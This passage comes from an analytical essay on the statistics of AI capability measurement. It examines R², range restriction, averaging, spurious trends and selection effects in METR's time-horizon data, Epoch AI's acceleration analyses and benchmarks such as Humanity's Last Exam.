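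The commenter also suggested why the slope had looked so steep. Ordinary regression minimises the vertical distances between the points and the line, but people who judge a chart by eye may not. A line that minimises the horizontal distances is steeper by a factor of 1/R², which is about two when R² is 0.51. The critic accepted the correction but pointed out that 0.51 is still much lower than 0.83.

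A member of the METR team attributed the drop to the narrower range of task lengths. If we tested models only on tasks that take people 47 minutes, length couldn't explain any of the differences in success, so R² would be zero. RE-Bench is very close to this case. Its R² of 0.01 comes from tiny differences in the recorded times of seven tasks, so we can't use it to judge whether longer tasks are harder.

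The same reply says that METR built SWAA to increase R² "in worlds where the trend is real". If models were no better at shorter tasks, adding SWAA would have lowered R². The paper gives a compatible reason, which is that METR needed shorter tasks to measure early models such as GPT-3, which failed every longer one. Kwa and colleagues say the SWAA task writers worked before seeing any model attempt the tasks, so they couldn't choose tasks to fit the line.

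### Testing the reply

The wider range of task lengths could alone explain the rise in R² from 0.51 without SWAA to 0.83 with it if adding SWAA made the spread of task lengths about 2.2 times as large. R²/(1 - R²) rises from 1.04 to 4.88, a factor of 4.7, and the square root of 4.7 is about 2.2.

We can estimate the real spread ratio from the size and range of each set. We first assume that every task counts equally and that the lengths in SWAA and HCAST are evenly spread, on a logarithmic scale, between the shortest and longest task in each set. The standard deviation of length is then 3.1 doublings without SWAA and 5.1 with it, so the spread ratio is 1.6. But a chart in the paper shows that most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes and most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds. If we instead spread HCAST from 4 minutes to 16 hours and SWAA from 2 to 15 seconds, the standard deviation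 is 2.3 doublings without SWAA and 5.0 with it, and the ratio is 2.2.

The wider range would raise R² from 0.51 to 0.74 with a ratio of 1.6, and to 0.83 with a ratio of 2.2. So the wider range explains most of the increase, and perhaps all of it.

Any remaining increase in R² probably comes from the limits on success rates. The calculation assumes equal scatter at every length, but a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, and 11 of the 13 models with SWAA scores averaged at least 95 per cent. With averages that high, success rates can't differ much from one short task to another, which reduces the typical distance from the line and raises R². If SWAA had no scatter, even the lower spread ratio of 1.6 would give an R² of about 0.82. This part of the increase doesn't make the line better at predicting success on a two-hour task.

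The same limits make METR's straight line fail at the extremes. It predicts more than 100 per cent success on tasks shorter than about 2 seconds and less than zero on tasks longer than about 10 hours. As the critic noticed, adding very long tasks that every model fails would keep flattening the line. The commenter instead fitted an S-shaped curve without SWAA and estimated from the data where it levelled off. That curve predicted only 70 per cent success on very short tasks. Without SWAA, the data provide little evidence of how models perform on tasks of a few seconds.

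The fit to the longer tasks can also be used to predict success on SWAA. The 13 models average about 27 per cent success on HCAST and RE-Bench combined, counting GPT-2 as failing every task there, as METR does. On the assumptions above, the average SWAA task is 9 to 10 doublings shorter. A slope of 0.076 per doubling then predicts 96 to 100 per cent success on SWAA, and the models average 92 per cent. If they had done no better on SWAA than on the longer tasks, R² for the combined data would have dropped to about 0.1. So METR's argument that SWAA was a real test of the trend is sound.

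The low R² within SWAA isn't evidence against the trend either. If SWAA had the same slope and scatter as HCAST, its narrow range would give it an R² between 0.11 and 0.16, which is lower than the actual figure of 0.27.

A narrower range may also explain why the R² for HCAST drops from 0.48 to 0.41 without the 21 tasks whose lengths are researchers' estimates, a result that critics of the study have raised. Estimates are more common among long tasks, so removing them probably narrows the range, and a 13 per cent reduction in the spread of lengths would produce the same drop. The drop could also mean that the researchers partly judged how hard the tasks looked, which would make the estimated times track difficulty too well.

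### Short and long tasks differ in kind

A more serious objection is that the SWAA tasks differ from the others in much more than length. On the estimates above, the gap between SWAA and the longer tasks accounts for between 74 and 86 per cent of the variance in length, so the R² of 0.83 depends largely on comparing a group of very short tasks with a group of much longer ones. Any other difference between the groups will look like an effect of length. This resembles the problem with extreme-groups samples, because METR has few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes.

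SWAA consists of multiple-choice questions, simple arithmetic and single words of code to fill in, which models answer directly from a short prompt. On the other two sets, models work as agents, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. GPT-3.5 scored 95 per cent on SWAA and 1 per cent on HCAST. Part of that drop must come from the length and difficulty of the tasks, but part may come from the need to use tools. Kwa and colleagues describe GPT-3 failing to write a command in the required format even after a reminder. They also note a jump in success rates between SWAA and HCAST that the logistic curves don't capture.

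SWAA and HCAST tasks were also timed differently. METR employees did the SWAA tasks in a special web application that timed only how long they took to read and answer each question. For HCAST, outside contractors worked in the same environment as the models. In a small review of recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent between 25 and 75 per cent of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

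The fit to HCAST alone is the best evidence that the trend isn't just a difference between task sets. All HCAST tasks require agents, and the slope is still -0.077 per doubling of task length. If a model merely did worse on agent tasks than on multiple-choice questions, there would be no such decline within HCAST.

Even within HCAST, longer tasks differ from shorter ones in more than length. Many of the short tasks are simple searches or small scripts, while the long ones more often need specialised knowledge of machine learning or cybersecurity. One critic gave the example of a script that converts data between formats, where adding many more fields of the same type could double or quadruple the time a person needs without making the job much harder for a model.

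Kwa and colleagues measured one such property by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or a changing environment. Messier tasks tended to be longer. Among HCAST tasks, each extra sign went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would predict, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. That may overstate its importance, because the researchers chose signs they expected to cause trouble for current models.

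They also tried lengthening a task directly. The original task asked for a fact from one of several local documents, and the modified version gave the files and folders meaningless names. People took 53 minutes on average instead of 24. On METR's line, that increase corresponds to a drop of about 8 percentage points in a model's success rate, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original prompt had named the document in a slightly misleading way, and o1 often searched for that exact name, failed to find it and guessed. The modified prompt dropped the name, so the experiment changed more than length. It still shows that a task can become much slower for people while becoming easier for a model.

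About half of the variance in AI success among HCAST tasks is unrelated to task length, and errors in the human times probably explain little of it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If individual times vary by that factor and METR averages about four per task, correcting for random timing error would raise the R² for HCAST only from 0.48 to roughly 0.5. Most of the remaining unexplained variance must come from the tasks and models. Models tend to do better or worse than length predicts on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so they share some sources of difficulty that human time doesn't measure.

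A later paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), found that the relationship is steeper at some task lengths than at others. It used results from 26 models on a newer set of 228 METR tasks, estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Overall, length predicted difficulty well. But between 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for models than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time.

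A low R² between 2 and 30 minutes would therefore reflect a weaker relationship as well as a narrow range. This finding gives the critic some support, because the relationship does weaken after the first few minutes, even though the trend resumes later. It also changes what a time horizon means. Nguyen and Fithian point out that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

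Task length can still be a useful measure. If long software tasks in ordinary work also tend to be messier and require more expertise, length can stand in for all of these difficulties. But the slope then depends on METR's particular mix of tasks, and it could change if a new set included long but routine tasks or short but obscure ones.

### The shortage of long tasks

The wide range of task lengths makes the overall trend easy to see but provides little information about any one part of it. The best models of 2025 had time horizons between 1 and 4 hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data contained only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 per cent of the tasks between 1 and 2 hours and none of the six between 2 and 4 hours. Its estimated time horizon was 59 minutes because its failures on those six pulled the logistic curve down.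 Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, which the critic suspects Anthropic had avoided training its models on. If that is right, the estimate partly reflects a gap in one subject.

Running the models more often on the same tasks doesn't help much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. In the extreme case where a model either always or never solves each task, 14 tasks provide only 14 independent results. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent could then easily score anywhere from 24 to 76 per cent.

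Task length is a weak guide to AI success among tasks that take 1 to 4 hours. At the HCAST slope, average success falls by only about 15 percentage points across that range. If the HCAST trend and scatter held exactly, length would account for 3 to 6 per cent of the variance in success among these tasks. Predicting which two-hour tasks a model can do requires looking at their subject and structure.

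METR acknowledged the shortage in a list of the study's limitations. It said that SWAA is of lower quality than some other easy benchmarks, but that without it the error bars would be very wide. METR considered this acceptable for estimating a trend over several years, since it hardly matters whether GPT-2's time horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. But it said the lack of tasks longer than 2 hours was becoming a problem for newer models.

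In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 old tasks and revised 53. The number of tasks rated at 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated time horizon was about 5 hours. The upper end of its 95 per cent interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The new suite still relies heavily on guesses about how long the longer tasks take people, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. With the new tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although some of this was random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, as we would expect if the results depend on the mix of tasks as well as their length.

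Better models soon reached the top of the new range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. When a model solves nearly every task, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the length of most tasks.

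In November 2026, METR introduced much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence about AI's ability to speed up its own development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For instance, METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

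Adding longer tasks extends the range, so it could raise R² again. But if the longest tasks are also the most open-ended, the combined fit will have the same weakness at the top of the range that SWAA caused at the bottom. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the roughly straight line found so far, and they recommend plotting each task's difficulty against its length whenever a suite grows. Including some long tasks with simple, checkable answers and some short tasks that require judgement would help separate the effect of length from that of open-endedness.

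## Averaging and trends over release date

METR's R² of 0.83 for success against task length is calculated from averages. Each point combines about eight attempts at one task by each of 16 models. Averaging removes noise, which raises R², but it doesn't make single attempts easier to predict.

Suppose a model passes half of all its attempts at a set of tasks. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. Task length accounts for 0.03 of this, other features that make a task hard for every model for 0.05, the model's own strengths and weaknesses for 0.07, and luck on the attempt for 0.10. Fifteen other models are equally capable overall but have different strengths. The R² for success against length then depends on what each point represents:

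| Each point on the plot | Variance from length | Other variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt by one model | 0.03 | 0.220 | 0.12 |
| One model's average over 8 attempts at a task | 0.03 | 0.133 | 0.18 |
| 16 models' average over 8 attempts each at a task | 0.03 | 0.055 | 0.35 |
| One model's average over 20 tasks of equal length, 8 attempts each | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.82 |
| 16 models' average over the same 20 tasks | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.92 |

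The slope is the same in every row. Averaging repeated attempts by one model removes only luck, so no number of attempts could raise R² above 0.20 here. Averaging over models also removes their individual strengths, and averaging over tasks of the same length removes nearly all variation except that due to length.

A model often passes or fails every attempt at the same task, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result in about 60 per cent of cases if attempts were independent once the model and the task's length are known. They actually had the same result in 83 per cent of cases.

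An R² calculated from averages supports predictions of similar averages. In the example, someone who knows the task length can predict a model's overall success rate across 20 tasks of that length, attempted eight times each, with a typical error of 8 percentage points. For a single attempt, the typical error is 47 points, compared with 50 without using length. Both errors come from the same relationship, so an R² of 0.82 from one study and 0.12 from another may not conflict.

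### Correlations between groups and individuals

Averaging can even reverse a correlation. The best-known demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census. Among individuals, being born abroad correlated weakly with being illiterate (0.12). But across the 48 states, the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate had a correlation of -0.53, and across nine larger regions it was -0.62. Immigrants were more often illiterate than other people, but they tended to live in states where the native-born population was more literate.

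The individual correlation combines a correlation between group averages with a correlation inside the groups:

r = r_between η_x η_y + r_within √((1 - η_x²)(1 - η_y²))

Here η_x² and η_y² are the shares of the variance in x and y that lie between groups. A plot of group averages shows only r_between, even if most of the variation is within groups.

Suppose an evaluator has thousands of answers from each of ten models and compares the answers' length with their quality. Differences between models account for 10 per cent of the variance in each measure. The models' averages correlate at 0.90, but among answers from the same model the correlation is -0.20. Across all answers, the correlation is 0.90 × 0.10 - 0.20 × 0.90, or -0.09. The evaluator could reasonably prefer a model that writes longer answers, but should expect the shorter of two answers from the same model to be slightly better.

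### METR's trend and the models in it

Plots of capability against release date usually rely on heavy averaging. METR's time horizon for one model summarises about a thousand attempts. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon for 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. Time horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly 12 doublings. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days.

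Because the time horizons span 12 doublings, typical errors of half a doubling (a factor of 1.4) would barely reduce R².

Keeping only record-setting models raises R² further. Epoch AI has published METR's original estimates for 33 models. For the 30 models from GPT-4 onwards, a line fitted to the logarithm of time horizon against release date has an R² of 0.72. Thirteen of them set a new record when they were released, and a line fitted to those alone has an R² of 0.96. The doubling time changes little, from 158 to 173 days, but the residual standard deviation falls from 0.97 doublings to 0.37.

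The record-setting models are the right sample for studying how fast the frontier moves, but a poor guide to how well release date predicts the time horizon of an arbitrary new model, because the fit leaves out every model that fell short of the record. The list of 30 models is also incomplete. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and in January 2026 it left some older models out of its new estimates because they had been far from the frontier.

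Errors shared by all the models also keep the points close to the line, because they move all the points in the same direction. If METR chose tasks that were easy for their length, every model's time horizon would be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's time horizon. The published intervals for most individual models imply a typical error of about half a doubling, which is larger than the 0.37 doublings between the record-setters and their trend line.

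An error that changed every time horizon by the same factor would affect neither R² nor the doubling time, but one that varied with task length would change the doubling time and could still leave R² high. Kwa and colleagues may have found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come with estimates of how long they would take people. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the SWE-bench estimates, which assume a person who knows the code well, may understate the time a contractor would need, especially on the easier tasks.

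### Correlations between unrelated trends

Statisticians have known for a century that unrelated series can correlate strongly if both change steadily over time. Udny Yule's *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) gave the example of England and Wales from 1866 to 1911, where the share of marriages held in the Church of England correlated with the death rate at 0.95. Both fell over the period, but it is implausible that church weddings affected the death rate.

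If METR's log time horizon and an unrelated series, such as a rent index, each had an R² of 0.96 against the date, and their departures from trend were uncorrelated, they would have an R² of 0.92 with each other.

A series can fit release date well without having a steady trend. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A standard significance test found a relationship between the two walks about three quarters of the time. The test assumes that the noise in each point is independent. In a random walk, one large step shifts every later value, so 50 points contain much less information than 50 independent ones. A single random walk fitted against the date has an average R² of about 0.44, even if it is as likely to go down as up.

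AI capability has risen, so the trend in METR's plot isn't spurious in that sense, but the same problem can still make the rate of progress look better established than it is. Suppose 12 models come out at equal intervals and each beats the last by a random amount, with the standard deviation of the amounts equal to their mean. R² against the date would be about 0.94, and ordinary regression would put the standard error of the growth rate at about 8 per cent of the rate. The true standard error would be about 32 per cent, because a lucky breakthrough raises the capability of all later models too.

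Kwa and colleagues calculated METR's interval of 166 to 240 days by redrawing the tasks and attempts 10,000 times while keeping the same 12 models. The interval therefore includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of models.

Granger and Newbold recommended looking at changes as well as levels. Among the 13 record-setting models from GPT-4 onwards, the time since the previous record explains only about 25 per cent of the variance in how much each model improved on that record, compared with the R² of 0.96 for levels. The trend closely tracks where the frontier was in a given year but is a poor guide to the size of the next jump.

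### How the doubling time has changed

METR's doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. When METR introduced its larger task suite in January 2026, it compared the new estimates with the old ones:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
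| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The brackets give 95 per cent intervals. The overall figure for the new tasks reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. METR notes that this fit is slightly less linear than before, with a slightly lower R².

Time horizons that double every 196 days grow 3.6-fold in a year, compared with 6.9-fold for a doubling time of 131 days. Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and METR concluded that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite.

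Later data hardly changed the result. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists METR's fitted doubling times, using data up to April 2026, as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. It also says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the figure for models since 2023, but the original paper's estimate was seven months.

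### Reconstructing the trend from overall accuracy

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend is almost built into the method. It estimates each model's time horizon using only the model's overall accuracy on HCAST and the distribution of task lengths, ignoring which tasks the model solved and assuming one logistic steepness for all models. The estimates follow the same log-linear trend.

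A METR staff member, speaking personally, replied that the logistic curve isn't responsible for the exponential trend. Replacing it with a straight line for each model made some individual fits very bad but still produced an exponential trend. The staff member attributed the trend to METR's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on those tasks rising at a roughly linear rate. Longer tasks are also fairly consistently harder for models, which makes it reasonable to summarise each model with one number.

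If tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 second to 30 hours, they would span 16.7 doublings in length. If a model solved every task up to some length and none beyond it, each extra 6 percentage points of accuracy would double its time horizon. A gain of 12 points a year would therefore double the time horizon every six months.

The actual results are close to this. Across all 33 models in Epoch AI's table, average score rises by about 5.9 points for each doubling of time horizon. For the 30 models from GPT-4 onwards, it rises by about 7 points, and average score predicts log time horizon with an R² of 0.99. The typical error is about 10 per cent of the time horizon. The simple rule predicts levels less well, because METR's tasks aren't perfectly evenly spread. It predicts a time horizon of about 5 minutes for a model that scores 50 per cent, but the March 2025 version of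 DeepSeek-V3 scored 50 per cent and had a time horizon of 23 minutes.

The critic is right that time horizon adds little to overall accuracy for ranking models on METR's tasks. But the method doesn't guarantee steady exponential growth. As another commenter pointed out, solving one more task keeps a model on the trend only if the model comes out at the right time. If scores had stopped rising for a year, time horizons would have stopped rising too. The steady rise in scores is therefore a finding about the models, even though task design mostly determines how scores convert to time horizons.

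Nguyen and Fithian reached a similar result with a different method. Their analysis also estimates each model's ability, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's log time horizons. They matched METR's values more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved estimates of time horizon did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method, which is meant to measure time horizon, may instead be measuring general ability on the task suite.

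### Has progress accelerated since 2024?

A high R² is weak evidence of whether a trend has changed speed. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the 17 models that set records on its capability index, ECI, between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with ECI rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, and had an R² of 0.965. Epoch AI's comparison with a single straight line implies that the single line had an R² of about 0.94. Allowing for a near doubling in the speed of progress therefore raised R² by less than 0.03.

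Epoch AI therefore used two measures that penalise extra parameters to compare the fits. The two-line fit did better on both, by odds of 13.5 to 1 on one and 5.7 to 1 on the other. The 90 per cent interval for the increase in speed was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smooth acceleration in this analysis.

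Searching for a break in a trend can also produce a false detection. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind ECI, tested a similar procedure on simulated data. When progress was steady, the procedure reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 54 per cent under some conditions. On real data, it found that progress was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of their twofold threshold for detection.

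A stronger test is whether a curve predicts results it wasn't fitted to. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning tasks. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, measured the errors over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process.

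On the first three measures, fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to other models gave the best predictions. Developers train reasoning models to work through problems at length before answering. These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The jump with reasoning models may also explain why the earlier analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That analysis used two lines that had to meet, and such lines can only approximate a sudden jump by bending before it.

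Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the main numbered releases from three large developers instead of record-setters alone. It also used daily values, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Its broad conclusions stayed the same.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

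### Do ECI and time horizon confirm each other?

Growth in both ECI and METR's time horizon sped up in 2024, and the two measures agree closely. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models in METR's data to fit a line predicting log time horizon from their capability score (ECI is a rescaled version of this score). On the remaining models, the line had an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62, among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. The capability score was validated on about as few, so its R² of 0.85 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.96.

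Some of this agreement must come from release date, since newer models score higher on almost everything. Among the 26 models from GPT-4 onwards that appear in both of Epoch AI's tables, ECI accounts for 89 per cent of the variance in log time horizon, and release date alone accounts for 68 per cent. After we subtract what release date predicts from each measure, the remainders still correlate at 0.82. Models that score higher on ECI than their release date predicts usually have longer time horizons than it predicts too, so this isn't a nonsense correlation like Yule's.

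The two measures may not be independent evidence of faster progress in general. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks are probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Epoch AI points out that developers have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and error works well. An acceleration confined to those areas would appear in both measures.

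The two measures could also share a distortion. As models improve, the tasks that best separate them change, from single-step questions to agent tasks in METR's suite and from older benchmarks to harder ones in ECI. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress could look like acceleration on both scales. ECI allows benchmarks to differ in how sharply they separate models, but it assumes that scores on all of them follow the same type of S-shaped curve. METR fits one curve per model across all its tasks, so it does not separately account for the change from single-step questions to agent tasks.

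## Tasks and models selected by their results

The calculations for range restriction assume that cases enter a sample because of their value on the predictor. Much AI data doesn't meet that assumption, because benchmark designers keep questions that models fail and drop questions that every model answers correctly, and researchers often study models that have already done well. Choosing cases by their outcomes changes the slope of the fitted line as well as R², so reporting the slope no longer solves the problem.

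### Selecting on the predictor or on the outcome

Suppose 15 models take a test, three at each of five levels of capability. The true line rises by 2 percentage points of test score per ECI point. At each level, one model scores on the line, one 12 percentage points below it and one 12 percentage points above it.

| Capability (ECI) | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
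| 130 | 28 | 40 | 52 |
| 135 | 38 | 50 | 62 |
| 140 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| 145 | 58 | 70 | 82 |
| 150 | 68 | 80 | 92 |

One analyst keeps only the models with a capability of at least 140, while another keeps only those that scored at least 60 on the test.

| Models kept | Number | R² | Slope | Residual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 9.8 |
| Capability of 140 or more | 9 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 9.8 |
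| Score of 60 or more | 8 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 7.5 |

The two smaller samples have similar R² values, but only the first has the right slope. By selecting on the score, the second analyst keeps all three of the most capable models but only the luckiest model at 135. The fitted line therefore predicts a score of 61 at that level, although the true average is 50. The residual standard deviation is also too small, so the analyst would be overconfident in the predictions.

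Whether a selection rule does this damage depends on what the analyst wants to predict. If the second analyst used test scores to predict capability, the slope would hardly change, from 0.34 ECI points per percentage point in the full data to 0.35 in the selected data.

The economist James Heckman developed a correction for samples selected in this way. It first uses data on both included and excluded cases to estimate each case's chance of being in the sample, then adds a term based on that chance to the regression. The method works reliably only if some variable affects inclusion without affecting the outcome. An evaluator's budget might be such a variable, if it affects which models the evaluator tests but not how well they perform. But leaderboards seldom list models that nobody submitted, so analysts usually lack the data for the first step.

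### Questions kept because models failed them

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. A designer runs it once and makes a benchmark from the 700 or so questions that it fails. The model's first score on this benchmark is zero by construction, but it would score about 30 per cent on a second run without having changed. A trend line that started from the first score would make that rise look like progress.

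Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excludes any question that a leading AI model could answer at the time it was created (University of Sydney, 2026). The low scores at its launch in early 2025 were partly a result of this filtering.

The same rule can make models look overconfident. Most models tested on Humanity's Last Exam had calibration errors above 70 per cent, meaning that their stated confidence was far higher than their accuracy. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 80 per cent sure of each of 100 answers and gets 20 of them wrong. On a benchmark made of those 20 questions, the model would be 80 per cent confident and always wrong. The filter could therefore explain much of the apparent overconfidence of the models that the designers used for filtering, and some of it in similar models.

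*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, applies a looser filter to easy questions. The researchers wanted questions that people find simple but models sometimes get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They ran five models four times each on every candidate question and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models failed. After further checks, 136 groups of four questions remained.

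A question could pass this filter largely by luck. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of failing, at least one of 20 attempts would fail 64 per cent of the time. Even with a 1 per cent chance, the figure would be 18 per cent. So the filter removes many of the easiest questions but still leaves some that are not very hard. The 18 models in the main comparison answered between 69 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try.

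Sixteen of those models came out after the designers had finished collecting questions, so their errors aren't just the failures that led the designers to choose those questions. Their error rates still don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because, as Kelly and colleagues say, the benchmark covers tasks selected to expose blind spots and is not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

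Kelly and colleagues also selected questions by how well people did on them. They had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3 per cent of the answers were right. They then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved. On the 136 original questions that passed this filter and a quality check, 90.8 per cent of the same answers were right. If all the candidates had been equally hard, the filter would still have raised the figure to about 88 per cent by keeping the questions on which people happened to do well. A new group of people would probably score below 90.8 per cent.

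Filtering on both human and model results also distorts the relationship between them. Suppose a task's difficulty for people and its difficulty for models are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.50 across all tasks. If a designer keeps only tasks that are harder than average for models and easier than average for people, the correlation among the remaining tasks is 0.14.

Kelly and colleagues found that models did no better on questions that all four people solved (89 per cent) than on questions that three of them solved (93 per cent). The filtering left only these two kinds of question, so the result is weak evidence on whether human difficulty predicts model difficulty over a wide range, as it does for METR's tasks.

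They also compared 19 categories of question and found a rank correlation of -0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, both of which people find easy. The filter may explain part of this correlation by lowering human accuracy most in the categories where models are strongest. A writer may need an unusually tricky logic question to make a strong model fail, and more people will get that question wrong too. A counting question can stay simple because models already get simple ones wrong.

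### Tasks expected to be solved soon

A benchmark is most useful to developers when the best models solve some but not all of its tasks. Designers therefore have a reason to choose tasks they expect models to solve within a year or two. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that designers often calibrate benchmarks to recent AI progress instead of human performance, and often include only tasks that are easy to grade.

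Choosing tasks this way makes the slope over time steeper. Suppose 100 tasks make up a job, AI models can do none of them today, and they will learn to do 10 more each year. A benchmark designer correctly picks the 20 that models will learn in the next two years. Benchmark scores then rise by 50 percentage points a year, while the share of the whole job that models can do rises by 10. Both trends are straight lines with an R² of 1, but the benchmark trend is five times as steep.

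A long series of benchmarks on which scores each rise from near zero to near 100 per cent within two years could therefore reflect designers' good judgement about what models will soon be able to do. The series shows real progress, since models keep solving tasks that were just beyond their ability. But it doesn't measure what proportion of all tasks they have solved, because designers leave out tasks that look too hard for the next few years.

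### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation flattens the slope and increases the share of the variance in scores that comes from chance. On a test of 500 questions, a model with a true score of 95 per cent will typically score about 1 percentage point above or below that through luck in the choice of questions. If the true scores of the leading models have a standard deviation of 1 point, about half of the variance in their measured scores comes from luck. Two such benchmarks could then correlate at no more than about 0.5 among those models, even if they measured the same ability.

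Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They began with 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers, mostly kept those that appeared in at least five reports, and added others to cover a range of designs. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by an estimate of the gap's standard error. With D for the result, the saturation index is

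index = exp(-D²)

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for "high", and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on how the standard error is estimated. The method treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, to keep the number of questions from having too much influence. Suppose the best model scores 90 per cent on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88 per cent. With 100 effective questions, D is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. A conventional calculation would use all 10,000 questions, giving a D of 4.5 and an index of practically zero, and so would easily separate the two models.

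The index also doesn't measure how close the models are to a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues include a ceiling in their definition of saturation, but they use the best score so far in its place. A hard benchmark on which the top five models all score 30 per cent would therefore get a high index. They acknowledge this and note that better models could make such a benchmark useful again.

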